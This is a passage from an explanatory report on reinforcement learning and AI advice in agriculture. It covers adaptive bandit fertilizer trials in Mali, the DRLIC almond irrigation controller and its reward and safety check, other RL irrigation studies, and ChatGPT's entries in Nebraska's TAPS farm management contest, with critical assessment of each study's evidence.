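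All the policies applied the full 200 kg, so measurements could only improve the timing. Measurements might be worth more to a policy that also had a reason to use less nitrogen. But the simulated measurements had no errors and were available immediately, while a real soil sample has to go to a laboratory. At that grain price, a 20 kg charge for a soil test is about 3.60 euros per hectare, or 36 euros for a 10-hectare field. If the test has the same total price for a 1-hectare field, it costs ten times as much per hectare.

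### A trial that adapts each season

Researchers usually find the best fertilizer practice for a region by testing several practices on equal numbers of plots for a few years. Many of the participating farmers therefore use a poor practice until the trial ends, even if early results suggest that it is poor.

Gautron, Baudry and colleagues treat the trial as a bandit problem in *A new adaptive identification strategy of best crop management with farmers*. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who does not know which machine pays best has to try different ones, but wastes every coin put into a bad one. Bandit problems are a simple form of RL in which each choice leads directly to a result, with no later steps to plan.

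The researchers simulated 500 maize farmers around Koutiala in southern Mali, on seven types of soil. Each season, between 250 and 350 of them volunteered to follow a recommendation. There were ten practices, with up to 70, 135 or 180 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Some included a later dose only if enough rain had fallen or the plants showed a nitrogen shortage. DSSAT supplied the harvests. The score for each one was the "yield excess":

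yield excess = yield − yield without fertilizer − 15 × nitrogen applied

The 15 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen is the average return for farmers in sub-Saharan Africa. A practice that used 70 kg of nitrogen and added 2,400 kg of grain would score 2,400 − (15 × 70) = 1,350 kg.

The algorithm ran separately for each soil type:

1. Before the first season, it gives every practice one imaginary result of 4,000 kg, the highest score possible.
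2. For each volunteer, it gives random weights to all the results recorded so far and uses them to calculate a score for each practice.
3. It recommends the practice with the highest score to that volunteer.
4. After the harvest, it adds the real results and repeats the process the next season.

When a practice has only a few results, the random weights change its score a lot, and the imaginary result raises it. The practice will sometimes score highest, so a few farmers will try it, even if it failed once in a freak season. After dozens of poor harvests, its score stays low and hardly any farmers receive it.

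### Judging a practice by its worst seasons

The score in step 2 is a risk measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). At the 30 percent level, it is the average of the worst 30 percent of outcomes, and at the 100 percent level, it is the ordinary average. Suppose one practice yields 3,000 kg every year, and another yields 5,000 kg in half of all years and 1,000 kg in the other half. Both average 3,000 kg, but the worst 30 percent of years average 3,000 kg with the first practice and 1,000 kg with the second. A household that depends on its maize for food would have good reason to prefer the first.

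The researchers compared the algorithm with trials that tested all the practices equally for three or five years and then gave everyone the one that seemed best. They repeated the 20-year simulation 960 times. The table shows, in kilograms of yield excess per hectare, the average of the worst 30 percent of results over the first four years and the total loss after 20 years compared with always using the best practice.

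| Method | Worst 30 percent, first 4 years | Total loss, 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 318 | 2,400 |
| Equal trial, 3 years | 168 | 3,385 |
| Equal trial, 5 years | 74 | 3,701 |

The bandit reduced the total loss by 29 to 35 percent. Averaged over 20 years, the reduction was about 50 to 65 kg per hectare per year, compared with average maize yields of 3,100 to 3,900 kg under the best practices. The benefit was greatest in the early years, when poor practices were still being assigned in the equal trials.

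Finding the best practice was hard for every method. On one common soil, 31 percent of farmers received the best practice over the 20 years with the five-year trial, compared with 50 percent with the bandit. If the trial had always picked the right winner, its figure would have been about 78 percent, so it must have picked correctly only about four times in ten, even with roughly 36 plots of each practice. On another soil, the two methods were almost level, at 27 and 26 percent.

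The advantage also depended on the risk measure. When the researchers used the ordinary average, the three-year equal trial did best. The bandit only matched the five-year trial, although the bandit's results varied less. Three years may have been enough to find a good practice because every harvest counts towards an average, while CVaR depends on the worst ones. Gautron and colleagues point out that nobody would know the right length for such a trial in advance.

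The simulation probably makes learning look faster than it would be on real farms. Each simulated farmer had different weather, even within the same season, so 300 harvests provided 300 samples of the climate. Real neighbors share much the same weather, so after one dry year an algorithm would have hundreds of results from dry conditions and none from wet ones, and might drop a practice that does well in most years. The simulated farmers also followed every recommendation exactly and had no pests or weeds.

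The idea dates from 2022, when Gautron, Baudry and colleagues published *Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers*. Baudry and Gautron's 2024 workshop paper, *Risk-Aware Bandits for Best Crop Management*, still relied on crop simulations. A single real trial would not settle whether the method works, because its result would depend heavily on the weather during the trial. Gautron and colleagues want tests in as many places as possible and acknowledge that this would be expensive.

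### Who pays for the experiments

Testing a policy in a simulator puts no crops at risk, but in a field trial the volunteers bear the losses while everyone who later uses the results benefits. The bandit reduces the average loss but does not spread it evenly among the volunteers. The published algorithm records each farmer's past losses but does not use them to choose the next recommendation, so the same farmer could receive a poor practice several years in a row.

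On five of the seven soils, where about two thirds of the farmers worked, the best practice was the 70 kg rate already recommended in the region. Some volunteers there would have done better to follow that advice than to join the trial. The recommended rate came from crop simulations, so it might not do as well in real fields. Still, an equal trial is a weak baseline when a reasonable recommendation already exists. The algorithm could start with earlier results for that rate, so that fewer farmers would have to test worse ones.

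Calculating the yield excess also requires knowing the yield without fertilizer. On a real farm, someone would have to leave a strip of maize unfertilized every year and accept a smaller harvest from it. The score doesn't include the prices of grain and fertilizer either, although a farmer might not have the cash for 180 kg of nitrogen per hectare.

Testing on small plots would limit the losses, and farmers often try new practices this way already. A practice that reduces yield by 500 kg per hectare would lose a farmer a tonne of maize on a 2-hectare field, but only 50 kg on a tenth of a hectare. The organizers could also compensate volunteers whose harvest falls short of the local average for the recommended rate.

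Faster learning also makes experiments cheaper. The Mali algorithm treats each practice as unrelated to the others, but a harvest at 100 kg of nitrogen also provides information about 120 kg. Arya and Lin (2025), in *Nonlinear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture*, use this by fitting a yield curve to all the results, for example:

yield = d + A × (1 − e^(−bN))

Here N is the nitrogen rate, d is the yield without fertilizer, A is the most that fertilizer can add, and b determines how quickly the yield levels off.

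The invented field from the first section, where profit peaked at 175 kg of nitrogen, illustrates the advantage. Suppose the farmer tries 100, 150 and 200 kg in three seasons with identical weather. The farmer earns 112.50 + 12.50 + 12.50 = 137.50 euros per hectare less than by using the best rate every season. The rates of 150 and 200 kg earn the same profit, so a program that only compares the three results cannot choose between them. A program that fits the right kind of curve to the results can calculate that 175 kg is best, although the farmer has never tried it.

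Arya and Lin tested their algorithms on records from real maize trials in the US Midwest. Each algorithm chose a nitrogen rate, and the researchers revealed only the recorded result for that rate, so no farmer had to risk a crop. Algorithms that assumed the right kind of curve generally learned faster and earned more, but those that assumed no particular curve were competitive when the data combined very different sites.

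These algorithms assume that the best rate is the same every season. Where it varies as much as it did in the central Illinois trials, even perfect learning would only produce a good fixed rate, much like MRTN.

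## Irrigation control on six almond trees

In the Lithuanian and Spanish pilots, people decided whether to follow the system's recommendations. DRLIC, an RL irrigation controller from the University of California, Merced, opened and closed the sprinklers itself. *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding and Du, 2024) describes a 15-day test on six young almond trees. DRLIC used 9.52 percent less water than a common scheme that replaces the water lost the day before, but only 3.79 percent less than a simple rule based on soil moisture. Simulations suggest that RL has a clearer advantage over such rules when water is scarce.

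### Sensors, actions and reward

Each tree had a sprinkler, a valve and two soil moisture sensors, which together covered the top 60 cm of soil. A solar-powered radio sent the readings to a server. The equipment cost about 295 dollars per tree, including 250 dollars for the sensors.

At 11 p.m. each day, when less water evaporates, the policy set the amount of water for each tree. Its inputs were the soil water at each tree, the month, that day's weather, and forecasts of the next day's rain and evapotranspiration (water lost from the soil by evaporation and from plants through their leaves). The server converted each amount into watering time at 0.46 mm per minute, so 5 mm took about 11 minutes.

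The reward depends on two limits for the water in the root zone. Above 180 mm, called field capacity, roots get too little oxygen. Below 120 mm, halfway between field capacity and the point at which plants wilt, the trees begin to suffer from drought. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Ding (2023) gives the penalty for each tree, here converted to millimeters:

| Soil water after one day | Penalty |
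|---|---|
| Above 180 mm | 3 × (soil water − 180) + 8 × irrigation |
| 120 to 180 mm | 3 × irrigation |
| Below 120 mm | 10 × (120 − soil water) + 1 × irrigation |

The reward is the negative sum of these penalties. The policy should learn to keep the soil just above 120 mm, because wetter soil wastes water and drier soil harms the tree.

As printed, however, the formula gives a smaller penalty when the soil is slightly below the limit. If the policy applies 10 mm and the soil ends just above 120 mm, the penalty is 3 × 10 = 30. If the soil ends at 119.5 mm, the penalty is 10 × 0.5 + 10 = 15. The designers lowered the penalty for irrigation below the limit so that the policy would water a dry tree, but this also reduces the penalty for keeping the tree slightly dry. They tried many combinations of weights and kept those that produced the best rewards. This is a poor way to test a reward function,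 because smaller penalties improve the reward even if the trees do no better.

### Training in a fitted model

Ding and Du estimated that training in a real orchard, with one decision a day, would take 384 years. They instead fitted a simple soil-water model to two months of sensor data. For one tree, in millimeters, it is:

soil water tomorrow = 0.973 × soil water today + 0.288 × (irrigation + rain) − 0.103 × evapotranspiration + 0.08

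They trained the policy with PPO in 30-day runs of this model, using nine years of local weather data. Training took about four hours on a desktop computer.

The model fits the data closely, partly because soil water changes little from one day to the next. Its coefficients are odd, since one millimeter of irrigation adds only 0.29 mm to the soil and one millimeter of evapotranspiration removes only 0.10 mm. The model predicts that trees given exactly as much water as they lose would soon dry out, but trees watered this way in the field test stayed too wet. The printed units may be inconsistent, or two months of data may have been too little to separate the effects of irrigation and weather.

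Saikai, Peake and Chenu, whose wheat study appears below, argue that policies trained in such fitted models have little practical relevance because the models are unreliable in conditions the records do not cover.

### The safety check

To guard against bad choices in unfamiliar conditions, DRLIC checks each decision before opening the valves:

1. The policy proposes an amount of water for each tree.
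2. The soil-water model predicts how wet the soil will be the next day.
3. If the prediction is too dry, the controller discards the proposal and replaces the water lost to evapotranspiration since the last irrigation.
4. The policy takes over again the next night.

Suppose the soil holds 122 mm of water, the policy proposes 3 mm of irrigation, no rain is due and evapotranspiration is 5 mm a day. The model predicts that the soil would end at 119.1 mm, so the controller rejects the proposal and applies the fallback of 5 mm. The same model predicts that this would still leave the soil at 119.7 mm, just below the limit. The fallback is cautious in that growers know it and it tends to overwater in practice, but it is not guaranteed to pass the check.

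In a simulated season from March to October, soil water fell below the limit on 21 days without the safety check and on none with it. Ding and Du attribute the 21 days to unfamiliar weather, although the reward, which favored slightly dry soil, may have contributed. The result is weak evidence that the check works, because the same model both predicted the soil water and simulated it. In a real orchard, an error in the model would affect both the policy and the safety check. If the model overestimated how long sandy soil stays wet, for example, the policy would learn to water too little and the check would not prevent it.

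The printed rule also adds up the shortfalls of all the trees, counting a surplus as a negative shortfall, so one very wet tree could cancel out a dry tree's shortfall. It tests only for drought, although the designers wanted to prevent overwatering too.

### Fifteen days in two raised beds

The six trees grew in two raised beds, about a meter apart. DRLIC watered the upper two. The soil-moisture rule controlled the middle two, starting irrigation when soil water fell to 126 mm and stopping it at 177 mm. The lower two received enough water each day to replace the previous day's evapotranspiration.

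DRLIC kept its trees above the drought limit. The trees on the soil-moisture rule fell below it for 18 hours at a time on four days, because the rule did not irrigate when soil moisture was still slightly above its trigger. DRLIC did slightly better than this rule on both water use and drought. The evapotranspiration scheme kept the soil much wetter than the trees needed, so it was an easier baseline to beat on water use. On two windy days, the safety check replaced DRLIC's decision with that scheme's.

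The abstract describes the saving as "up to 9.52%", but in the results that figure is the average over the 15 days. With two trees per method, differences between the trees could easily produce a gap of that size. Ding and Du cite daily evapotranspiration figures ranging from 3.0 to 5.1 mm among trees in one orchard. They did not swap the methods between trees, so position in the beds could also have affected the result.

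Water stored in the soil also complicates the comparison. A controller that lets the soil dry from 180 to 120 mm can apply 60 mm less without reducing what the tree uses, but it can do this only once. Over 15 days, this could account for a large part of any saving. In the simulated season, DRLIC used 10.21 percent less water than the evapotranspiration scheme and 3.93 percent less than the soil-moisture rule. This suggests that the savings could last, but the figures depend on the fitted model.

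The test ended long before a harvest could show any effect on yield. It used soil moisture as a proxy for tree health. A drought that does little visible damage to an almond tree in one year can reduce its crop the next. Roots in an orchard also spread through far more soil than the 2.7 cubic meters in the beds.

Salt buildup is another slow problem. Irrigation water contains dissolved salt, most of which stays in the soil when the tree takes up the water. If each liter contains half a gram, 1,000 mm of irrigation leaves 5 tonnes of salt per hectare. Winter rain or extra irrigation has to wash this salt below the roots. DRLIC's reward treats all water above field capacity as waste, so in a dry region the policy could save water for several years while salt built up.

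Ding and Du calculate that the equipment would pay for itself in half a month. They assume one set of sensors for about 600 trees, whereas every tree in the test had its own. They also assume that water costs 11.30 dollars per tree per month, or 1,130 dollars per acre. At a tenth of that price, payback would take about four and a half months. Ding and Du estimate that DRLIC could save California's almond growers 19.94 billion gallons of water a year, although growers may use the saved water elsewhere, as some in Kansas did.

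### Comparisons with simple rules

The field test did not compare DRLIC with an obvious alternative, which is to solve Ding and Du's soil-water model for the amount of irrigation that leaves exactly 120 mm in the soil. In the example above, that amount is about 6 mm. A controller could do this every night with the same sensors and forecasts, and without RL. Errors in the model would affect this method, but they also affect DRLIC. RL has little to plan when water is unlimited and the only aim is to keep the soil above a fixed level.

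Saikai, Peake and Chenu (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback*, gave RL a harder task, maximizing the profit from irrigated wheat at Goondiwindi in eastern Australia. They used APSIM, the simulator behind FARMSCAPE. Each day the policy received the crop's growth stage, its leaf area, the water in five soil layers, and the total rain and irrigation so far. It then applied 0 to 40 mm. The reward over a season, in Australian dollars per hectare, was:

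profit = 0.25 × yield in kg − 0.60 × irrigation in mm

The policy trained on 20,000 simulated seasons with weather from 1981 to 2010. In tests on the next ten years, it earned an average of 1,730 dollars, compared with 1,595 for a rule that refilled the soil to 95 percent of its capacity whenever it fell below 50 percent. The policy did better every year, by 2 to 17 percent. It earned at least 96 percent of the maximum that Saikai and colleagues estimated by training a separate policy on each test year's weather.

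However, the comparison gave RL an advantage, because training adjusted about 1.4 million numbers in the policy's network while nobody tuned the two numbers in the rule. The rule might have earned more with a trigger of 40 or 60 percent. It also beat the policy in the wet seasons of 1983 and 1984, even though the policy had trained on both. Saikai and colleagues expect the policy to perform worse on real farms, since they trained and tested it in the same simulator.

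Kelly, Foster and Schultz (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Assessing the value of deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling*. They trained an RL policy to maximize profit in AquaCrop, which simulates how crops respond to water, and compared it with optimized soil-moisture thresholds. RL did better under extreme conditions, such as no rain or severe limits on water. When rainfall varied a lot, the thresholds did as well or better. This is probably because a policy can plan ahead when the weather is predictably dry but gains little from planning when rain is unpredictable. Thresholds work without prediction because the sensors register rain after it falls.

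*Closing the Gap to the Oracle* (Schuetze, Kunze and Grové, 2026) also used AquaCrop, testing RL on maize in Tunis and Nebraska under strict seasonal water limits. An ordinary RL policy failed to learn a stable strategy when water was tight. The paper's improved version of PPO received only five variables and was rewarded during the season for using water efficiently. It also used action masking, which removes any choice that would exceed the remaining allowance, so the policy can never break the limit. The Dutch wheat policies, by contrast, were only penalized for breaking theirs.

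The improved policy reached about 93.5 percent of the yield of a perfect-foresight schedule. Better forecasts could add at most roughly the remaining 6.5 percent, and some of that gap may come from imperfect training instead. Schuetze and colleagues also report profits up to 66 percent higher than the baseline, apparently the ordinary RL policy that had failed under tight limits. Their conference abstract gives no result for an optimized threshold, so it does not show whether the improved policy would beat one.

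In *Mímir*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later compared several controllers, including DRLIC, in a simulation using records from potato and maize fields in Michigan, Texas and Colorado. They gave each controller a score that combined water use, drought stress, runoff and drainage, where lower was better. Their version of DRLIC used the least water but had the worst score, 924, because it let the crops become too dry. A simple threshold rule, which refilled the soil when half the available water was gone, scored 134. A working safety check should have prevented DRLIC from letting the crops get so dry, so its result may reflect how they adapted it more than its original design.

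The growers' actual irrigation scored 791, nearly as badly as DRLIC. Either the growers irrigated very poorly or the cost formula leaves out things that mattered to them. Liu and colleagues' own system, Mímir, scored 101 and used about a quarter as much water as the simple rule. In Mímir, a language model proposes an amount of water, and a simulator tests that amount and some alternatives before the system chooses one. When the researchers removed the simulator, water use fell sharply and the cost rose almost fivefold, so testing the options first clearly helped, at least within their simulation.

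### When planning ahead pays

Suppose a maize grower has 100 mm of water left for the season, enough for two applications. During an early dry spell, each application would add 400 kg of grain per hectare. Each would add 1,000 kg at flowering if the weather is dry then too. A fixed threshold uses all the water early and gains 800 kg. Saving the water gains 2,000 kg if flowering is dry but nothing if it rains. Saving is better on average if the chance of dry weather at flowering is above 800 ÷ 2,000, or 40 percent.

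RL can learn such odds from thousands of simulated seasons, and a reliable forecast can improve its estimates. A grower with enough water for both dry spells would irrigate each time and wouldn't need the odds. A simple rule can also include some planning, such as letting the soil get drier before flowering than during it. A fair test of RL should therefore compare it with thresholds tuned for each growth stage, the local soil and the water allowance.

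Even a tuned threshold may not suit every year. In simulations of Michigan potatoes in *AquaCrop modeling for sustainable potato irrigation*, the best threshold on sandy loam in wet years was 70 percent of field capacity. In dry years, yield kept rising as the threshold increased to 90 percent, but going from 80 to 90 percent doubled irrigations from 13 to 26. A grower does not know in spring whether the year will be wet or dry. A policy that adjusts as the season develops could help, but so could a grower raising the threshold after a dry month.

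Thresholds are much easier to explain. A grower told to "irrigate when half the available water is gone" knows what to do and which reading to check. The Australian wheat policy instead gives a probability for each amount and picks one at random. On one day in 2020, it gave a 41 percent chance of no irrigation and a 15 percent chance of 40 mm. In two simulations of that year with the same weather, it irrigated on quite different dates and applied 350 and 320 mm. The yields differed by only 1 kg per hectare, but a grower who saw both schedules might reasonably doubt that either was the best.

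### Tests over a full season

As of late 2026, no published field trial appears to have used an RL policy to irrigate a crop for a full season. A 2026 review, *Integrated strategies for enhanced drought tolerance in tomato*, describes a 56-day field test of a PPO policy that used 55 percent less water than manual irrigation. That saving depends heavily on how much the manual irrigators overwatered. In *Integrating Recurrent Neural Networks and Deep Q-Networks for Precision Irrigation Control*, a DQN policy used 16.6 to 25.3 percent less water than conventional methods and kept the soil above the drought limit, but this was on a testbed.

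*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Irrigation Optimization Based on Crop Soil Dynamics* uses data from vineyards in Trentino, Italy, covering the 2023 and 2024 growing seasons. It reports a 19 percent reduction in seasonal water use for a PPO policy trained in a digital twin. But evaluating a policy on field data, rather than irrigating with it, requires a model to estimate how the vines would have responded to irrigation they never received.

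Other methods have longer field records. The tomato review also describes a three-year trial of an adviser that predicted soil water with machine learning and then searched for a good irrigation schedule. The adviser saved 32.66 percent of the water without a significant loss of yield. Part of the saving probably came from supplying only 80 percent of the crop's estimated water needs, which requires no machine learning.

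*Optimization of water-saving irrigation decision using dynamic spatiotemporal graph neural networks* compared a neural network's advice with traditional irrigation in three regions over two seasons:

| Region | Traditional water (mm) | Guided water (mm) | Change in yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 485 | 425 | +3.8% |
| B | 512 | 432 | +4.2% |
| C | 468 | 402 | +3.5% |

The network predicted soil moisture, and the system irrigated when the prediction approached the level that would harm the crop. This is a threshold rule with a learned forecast, so it can respond to expected weather while the grower can still see why it irrigates. The trial compared it with a fixed traditional schedule, so any benefit from the forecast cannot be separated from the benefit of using an ordinary threshold.

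Even a low-cost controller with hand-written rules has been tested through to harvest. *Development and field evaluation of a low-cost fuzzy logic irrigation controller* describes one that watered a vineyard for longer when the soil was dry and the weather hot and sunny, and stopped after rain. By harvest in September 2024, the vineyard had used less water and produced better grapes than an adjacent plot under conventional irrigation. There was only one plot of each kind, so differences in the soil or vines could explain some of these results.

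A stronger trial would randomly assign blocks of the same orchard to either an RL policy or a tuned threshold, with the same sensors and water allowance. For almonds, it would need to measure yield and soil salt over several years.

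## A chatbot in the Nebraska farm management contest

No RL policy appears to have irrigated a crop for a full season, but a general-purpose chatbot has helped manage a crop for that long. Researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln entered ChatGPT-4o in a farm management contest against experienced growers. The chatbot's entry finished in the top third on yield, but its irrigation efficiency was below average and its profit was unremarkable. The other teams' results suggest that luck has a large effect on these rankings.

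### How the contest works

The contest, Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS), began at North Platte in 2017. Teams decide how to manage a crop, and university staff carry out the decisions on small plots in a shared field. UNL-TAPS's *Farm Management Competitions Report* covers the 2024 season, when 38 teams entered the main maize contest. Each team had three randomly placed plots totaling less than 0.2 hectares. The organizers scaled the results up to a 3,000-acre farm (about 1,200 hectares) so teams had a realistic amount of grain to sell.

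Teams made eight decisions: when to kill the cover crop, which variety to sow, how densely to sow it, which crop insurance to buy, how much nitrogen and water to apply and when, whether to spray insecticide, and how to sell the grain. They could fertilize up to seven times and irrigate twice a week. Every team received soil and leaf test results and could use commercial moisture sensors and crop models.

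There are awards for profit, yield and efficient use of inputs. The efficiency score compares each team with a control that receives no irrigation and almost no nitrogen:

efficiency = (yield ÷ control yield − 1) ÷ [(1 + irrigation ÷ control's water use) × (1 + nitrogen applied ÷ control's nitrogen uptake)]

Suppose a team yields 40 percent more than the control, irrigates with 40 percent of the water the control used, and applies as much nitrogen as the control took up. Its score is 0.40 ÷ (1.4 × 2) = 0.14.

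The organizers also discourage teams from pursuing yield at any cost. UNL-TAPS's *2025 Sprinkler Irrigated Corn Farm Management Competition-ENREEC* sets prizes of $1,500 each for profit and efficiency in a contest near Mead. The yield prize was only $250 to $500, depending on how profitable the winning farm was.

The table gives some results from North Platte in 2024.

| Farm | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Irrigation (mm) | Yield (t/ha) | Efficiency | Profit ($/ha) |
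|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner on yield and profit | 215 | 228 | 18.5 | 0.141 | 440 |
| Winner on efficiency | 123 | 197 | 17.9 | 0.168 | 331 |
| University benchmark | 196 | 181 | 18.5 | 0.159 | 309 |
| Most nitrogen and water | 359 | 373 | 17.6 | 0.073 | −116 |
| No nitrogen or irrigation | 0 | 0 | 12.9 | – | −148 |

The university benchmark, which could not win prizes, had the highest yield by a small margin, the second-best efficiency and the third-best profit of the farms in the report.

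### What ChatGPT decided

Nipuna Chamara, an engineer at the university, and colleagues published the experiment in 2026 as *Can generative AI make farming decisions?* Co-author Cory Walters summarizes it in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026). The team gave ChatGPT data on soil, weather and past performance, and it recommended what to do throughout the season. People sold the grain. They also changed some of ChatGPT's recommendations when they had information about the situation that it lacked, or when conditions changed.

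Walters describes the recommendations as logical, timely and practical. The chatbot struggled when it lacked live weather forecasts, irrigation costs or data on how the soil varied across the field.

Farms.com's *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026) reports that Chamara first entered in 2024, typed in the data by hand and came seventh on yield. The entry was probably in the main North Platte contest, because Nebraska's other contests that year had at most 18 teams, too few for seventh place to be in the top third.

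The chatbot's yield was statistically higher than the average of the farmers' plots. Its irrigation efficiency, the grain gained over the control per unit of irrigation, was below average. This counts only mildly against the chatbot, because the measure favors farms that barely irrigate. The North Platte farm with the fourth-highest irrigation efficiency applied only 32 mm and lost 383 dollars per hectare, more than any other farm.

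Walters attributes the entry's limited profit partly to simple marketing decisions, which the chatbot did not make. This is plausible, given how much prices varied. Six North Platte teams waited until the contest closed to sell and received 4.09 dollars a bushel. The best price without an insurance payout was 4.34 dollars, earned by a team that arranged some of its sales in April and May. At the average yield, the difference is worth about 162 dollars per hectare, more than the gap in profit between first and second place.

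However, spending too much on inputs can wipe out the benefit of a high yield. Three of the eleven highest-yielding farms in the 2024 report lost money, and two of those three had sold their grain for more than the average price.

### How much one entry can prove

Two farms at North Platte made almost the same decisions. They planted the same variety at the same density, killed the cover crop at the same time and sprayed the same insecticide. One applied 215 kg of nitrogen and 228 mm of water, and the other applied 219 kg and 225 mm. They sold their grain at the same average price. Yet the first yielded 18.5 tonnes per hectare and won the yield and profit awards, while the second yielded 16.8 tonnes and earned about a third as much profit.

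The timing of the nitrogen may explain some of the 1.6-tonne gap between these two farms. The winner applied about half its nitrogen at planting, while the other farm split a similar amount between planting and mid-June. Soil differences between plots probably explain some of the gap too. The seventh-highest yield in the report was only 1.0 tonne above the average, which is less than that gap, so good plots could contribute a lot to a place in the top third. Plot differences do not always matter this much, though. The two farms that received no irrigation and only the starter fertilizer had yields within 0.1 tonnes of each other.

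The statistical test on yield does not solve this problem, because it compares only a few plots in one season. It cannot show that the chatbot would do as well in another year, or even in a second conversation about the same field. The choice of variety alone could have made much of the difference, and a team with no knowledge of maize could also have picked a suitable one from the 32 that seed companies had recommended for the field.

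The human changes make it even harder to judge the chatbot. Chamara also had help from agronomists and agricultural economists, who might have done well without it. A better experiment would enter three farms: one that follows the chatbot exactly, one where experts may overrule it, and one where the same experts work alone. The university benchmark is another useful comparison because Nebraska growers can already get advice from the university's extension service.

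Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o since the experiment. The study appeared in April 2026, two growing seasons after Chamara's first entry. Field evidence on chatbots will usually be out of date, because a maize contest produces one result a year. Researchers could get an earlier indication by giving a new model the data from a past season, one day at a time, and comparing its recommended amounts with those of the real teams, whose yields and profits are known. The published results must not be in the model's training data.

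### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

In 2025 Chamara's team entered again with a newer system that could look up weather and market news. The team also uploaded results from past contests, which must have covered other fields or crops because the Mead maize contest was in its first year. This time the chatbot also advised on marketing, and suggested fixing a grain price early because new tariffs were unsettling the market.

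*AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* reports that the team won first place for yield at Mead. A headline in IANR News' *TAPS*, the university's news page about the contest, calls the team's work a "winning contest entry". But the official list of winners in Nebraska Extension's *Top Farm Management Strategies Recognized at Ninth Annual TAPS Awards* (2026) gives the yield award to a six-person team that does not include Chamara.

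Both accounts could be true if the chatbot's entry had the highest yield but was not eligible for a prize. At North Platte in 2024, the university benchmark similarly yielded slightly more than the farm that won the award. Until the team's figures clear up the discrepancy, the 2025 result is weak evidence that the chatbot had improved. A high yield would also be little evidence of profit or efficiency, and other teams won those awards at Mead.

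UNL-TAPS's *Competitions* lists four contests for 2026, three with maize and one with soybeans, with four plots for each team. Teams' decisions stay confidential until the season ends, so a chatbot cannot copy a successful rival. The results were not yet public in early December 2026. The previous year's awards took place at the end of January.

Other states run similar contests. Kansas State University reports 24 farms at each of two sites in 2025, again with four plots per farm, and Colorado State University began its fourth contest in 2026. Researchers could learn more from entering the same chatbot with the same instructions in several states for one year than from several years at North Platte, because the entries would face different soils and weather.

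### What the chatbot was optimizing

Wu and colleagues trained their language model on simulated profit, but ChatGPT had no reward formula. Its developers trained it to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, and neither step depended on the harvest.

The chatbot's advice therefore probably resembles the farming advice in its training text, much of which aims at high yields. Its good yield and poor irrigation efficiency fit this explanation, though one entry cannot confirm it. The missing irrigation cost may have had the same effect, because without a price for water the chatbot had little basis for limiting its use. The policy that Tao and colleagues trained with free water overused it for the same reason.

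A grower can tell the chatbot to "maximize profit", but it also needs prices. At Mead in 2025, nitrogen cost 0.60 dollars a pound and irrigation 6.50 dollars per acre-inch. With maize at 4.70 dollars a bushel, a kilogram of nitrogen has to add at least 7.1 kg of grain to pay for itself, and a millimeter of water at least 3.4 kg per hectare. The chatbot can easily do this arithmetic, but estimating how much grain the next dose will add in that field is much harder. RL policies learn this from thousands of simulated seasons.

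Researchers could easily test whether the prompt changes the chatbot's objective, without planting anything. They could give the chatbot the same field data with three different instructions, one for each TAPS award, and repeat each several times because its answers vary. If it follows the instructions, it should recommend less nitrogen for efficiency than for profit. In 2024 the efficiency winner used 92 kg per hectare less than the profit winner. If all three prompts produce much the same plan, the chatbot is giving standard advice regardless of what the grower asks for.

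A chatbot that follows instructions can still be given a bad one. The efficiency award covers a single season, so it can reward a team for using up nitrogen already in the soil. The 2024 winner applied 123 kg of nitrogen and harvested 17.9 tonnes of grain per hectare. Even if the grain contained only 1 percent nitrogen, the harvest removed 179 kg. Removing more nitrogen than was applied may do no harm for one year after soybeans, as in that field, but it could not continue for long. A control plot in a nearby contest field had grown maize every year since 2021 without added nitrogen or irrigation. It yielded 5.4 tonnes, compared with 13.0 tonnes for the control after soybeans.

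RL makes the objective easier to check, because anyone can read the reward function before the season starts. The chatbot's advantage is that it can consider all eight TAPS decisions from a written description of the rules. The DSSAT policies covered only two, nitrogen and irrigation, and extending them to insurance or insecticide would require new simulations.

### What growers can learn from a contest

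Growers can inspect the crop themselves at TAPS, whereas with a simulation paper they have to trust a model of somebody else's field. CropWatch's *2026 UNL-TAPS Field Days Set for Mead, Gothenburg and North Platte* (2026) invited farmers and crop advisers to see the competing plots from the end of June. All the teams in a contest share the same weather and field, so a losing team cannot easily blame either, and some of the winners are farmers whom visitors may know.

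Science Societies reports that contestants compare their decisions with their rivals' at the end of the season and consider changes on their own farms. Brenda Ortiz, who leads a similar contest in Alabama, told Alabama Extension that farmers can "see themselves and other farmers reflected in those management strategies". Brian Lengel, a Colorado competitor, says in the Irrigation Innovation Consortium's *Producers on CSU-TAPS Benefits* that he used the contest to try an unfamiliar soil moisture probe and a different maize variety. A failed experiment in the contest lowers a grower's ranking but not their income.

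Contests can also make a general principle concrete. In North Platte's second maize contest in 2024, two university farms each applied 247 kg of nitrogen per hectare. One applied it all by mid-June, and the other split it into six applications. The farm that split its nitrogen yielded 2.9 tonnes more, although it also received 30 mm more water.

Because the teams face no real losses, one that wants to win may take risks it would avoid at home. University staff also do all the fieldwork, whereas a farmer with several fields to irrigate may not be able to follow the same advice on time. Growers who see only the final ranking cannot tell which of a chatbot's decisions helped. They could judge the chatbot better if its team published the prompts, the recommendations and every human change once the season's results were out.

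## Randomised trials of fertilizer and planting advice

A randomised trial can show whether farmers other than a single contest entrant would follow the same advice, because researchers choose at random who receives it and the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. What farmers then buy and plant is better evidence of trust than their survey answers about whether they would prefer a person or an algorithm. The trials described here did not test systems that learned by RL. In Nigeria, farmers who received fertilizer recommendations for their own fields harvested 7 to 8 percent more. The gain was 18 to 20 percent when researchers added free fertilizer or information about price risk. In India, a monsoon forecast led some farmers to plant more land and others to plant less, depending on what they had expected.

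Researchers usually count everyone they offered the advice to, including farmers who ignored it. The result is therefore roughly:

effect of offering advice = share of farmers who act on it × average gain among those who do

Advice has an effect only if it is useful and growers trust it enough to follow it. The trials below assigned whole villages to each group because neighbors share advice. They kept the groups fixed, unlike the adaptive trial designed for Mali.

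### RiceAdvice in Kano

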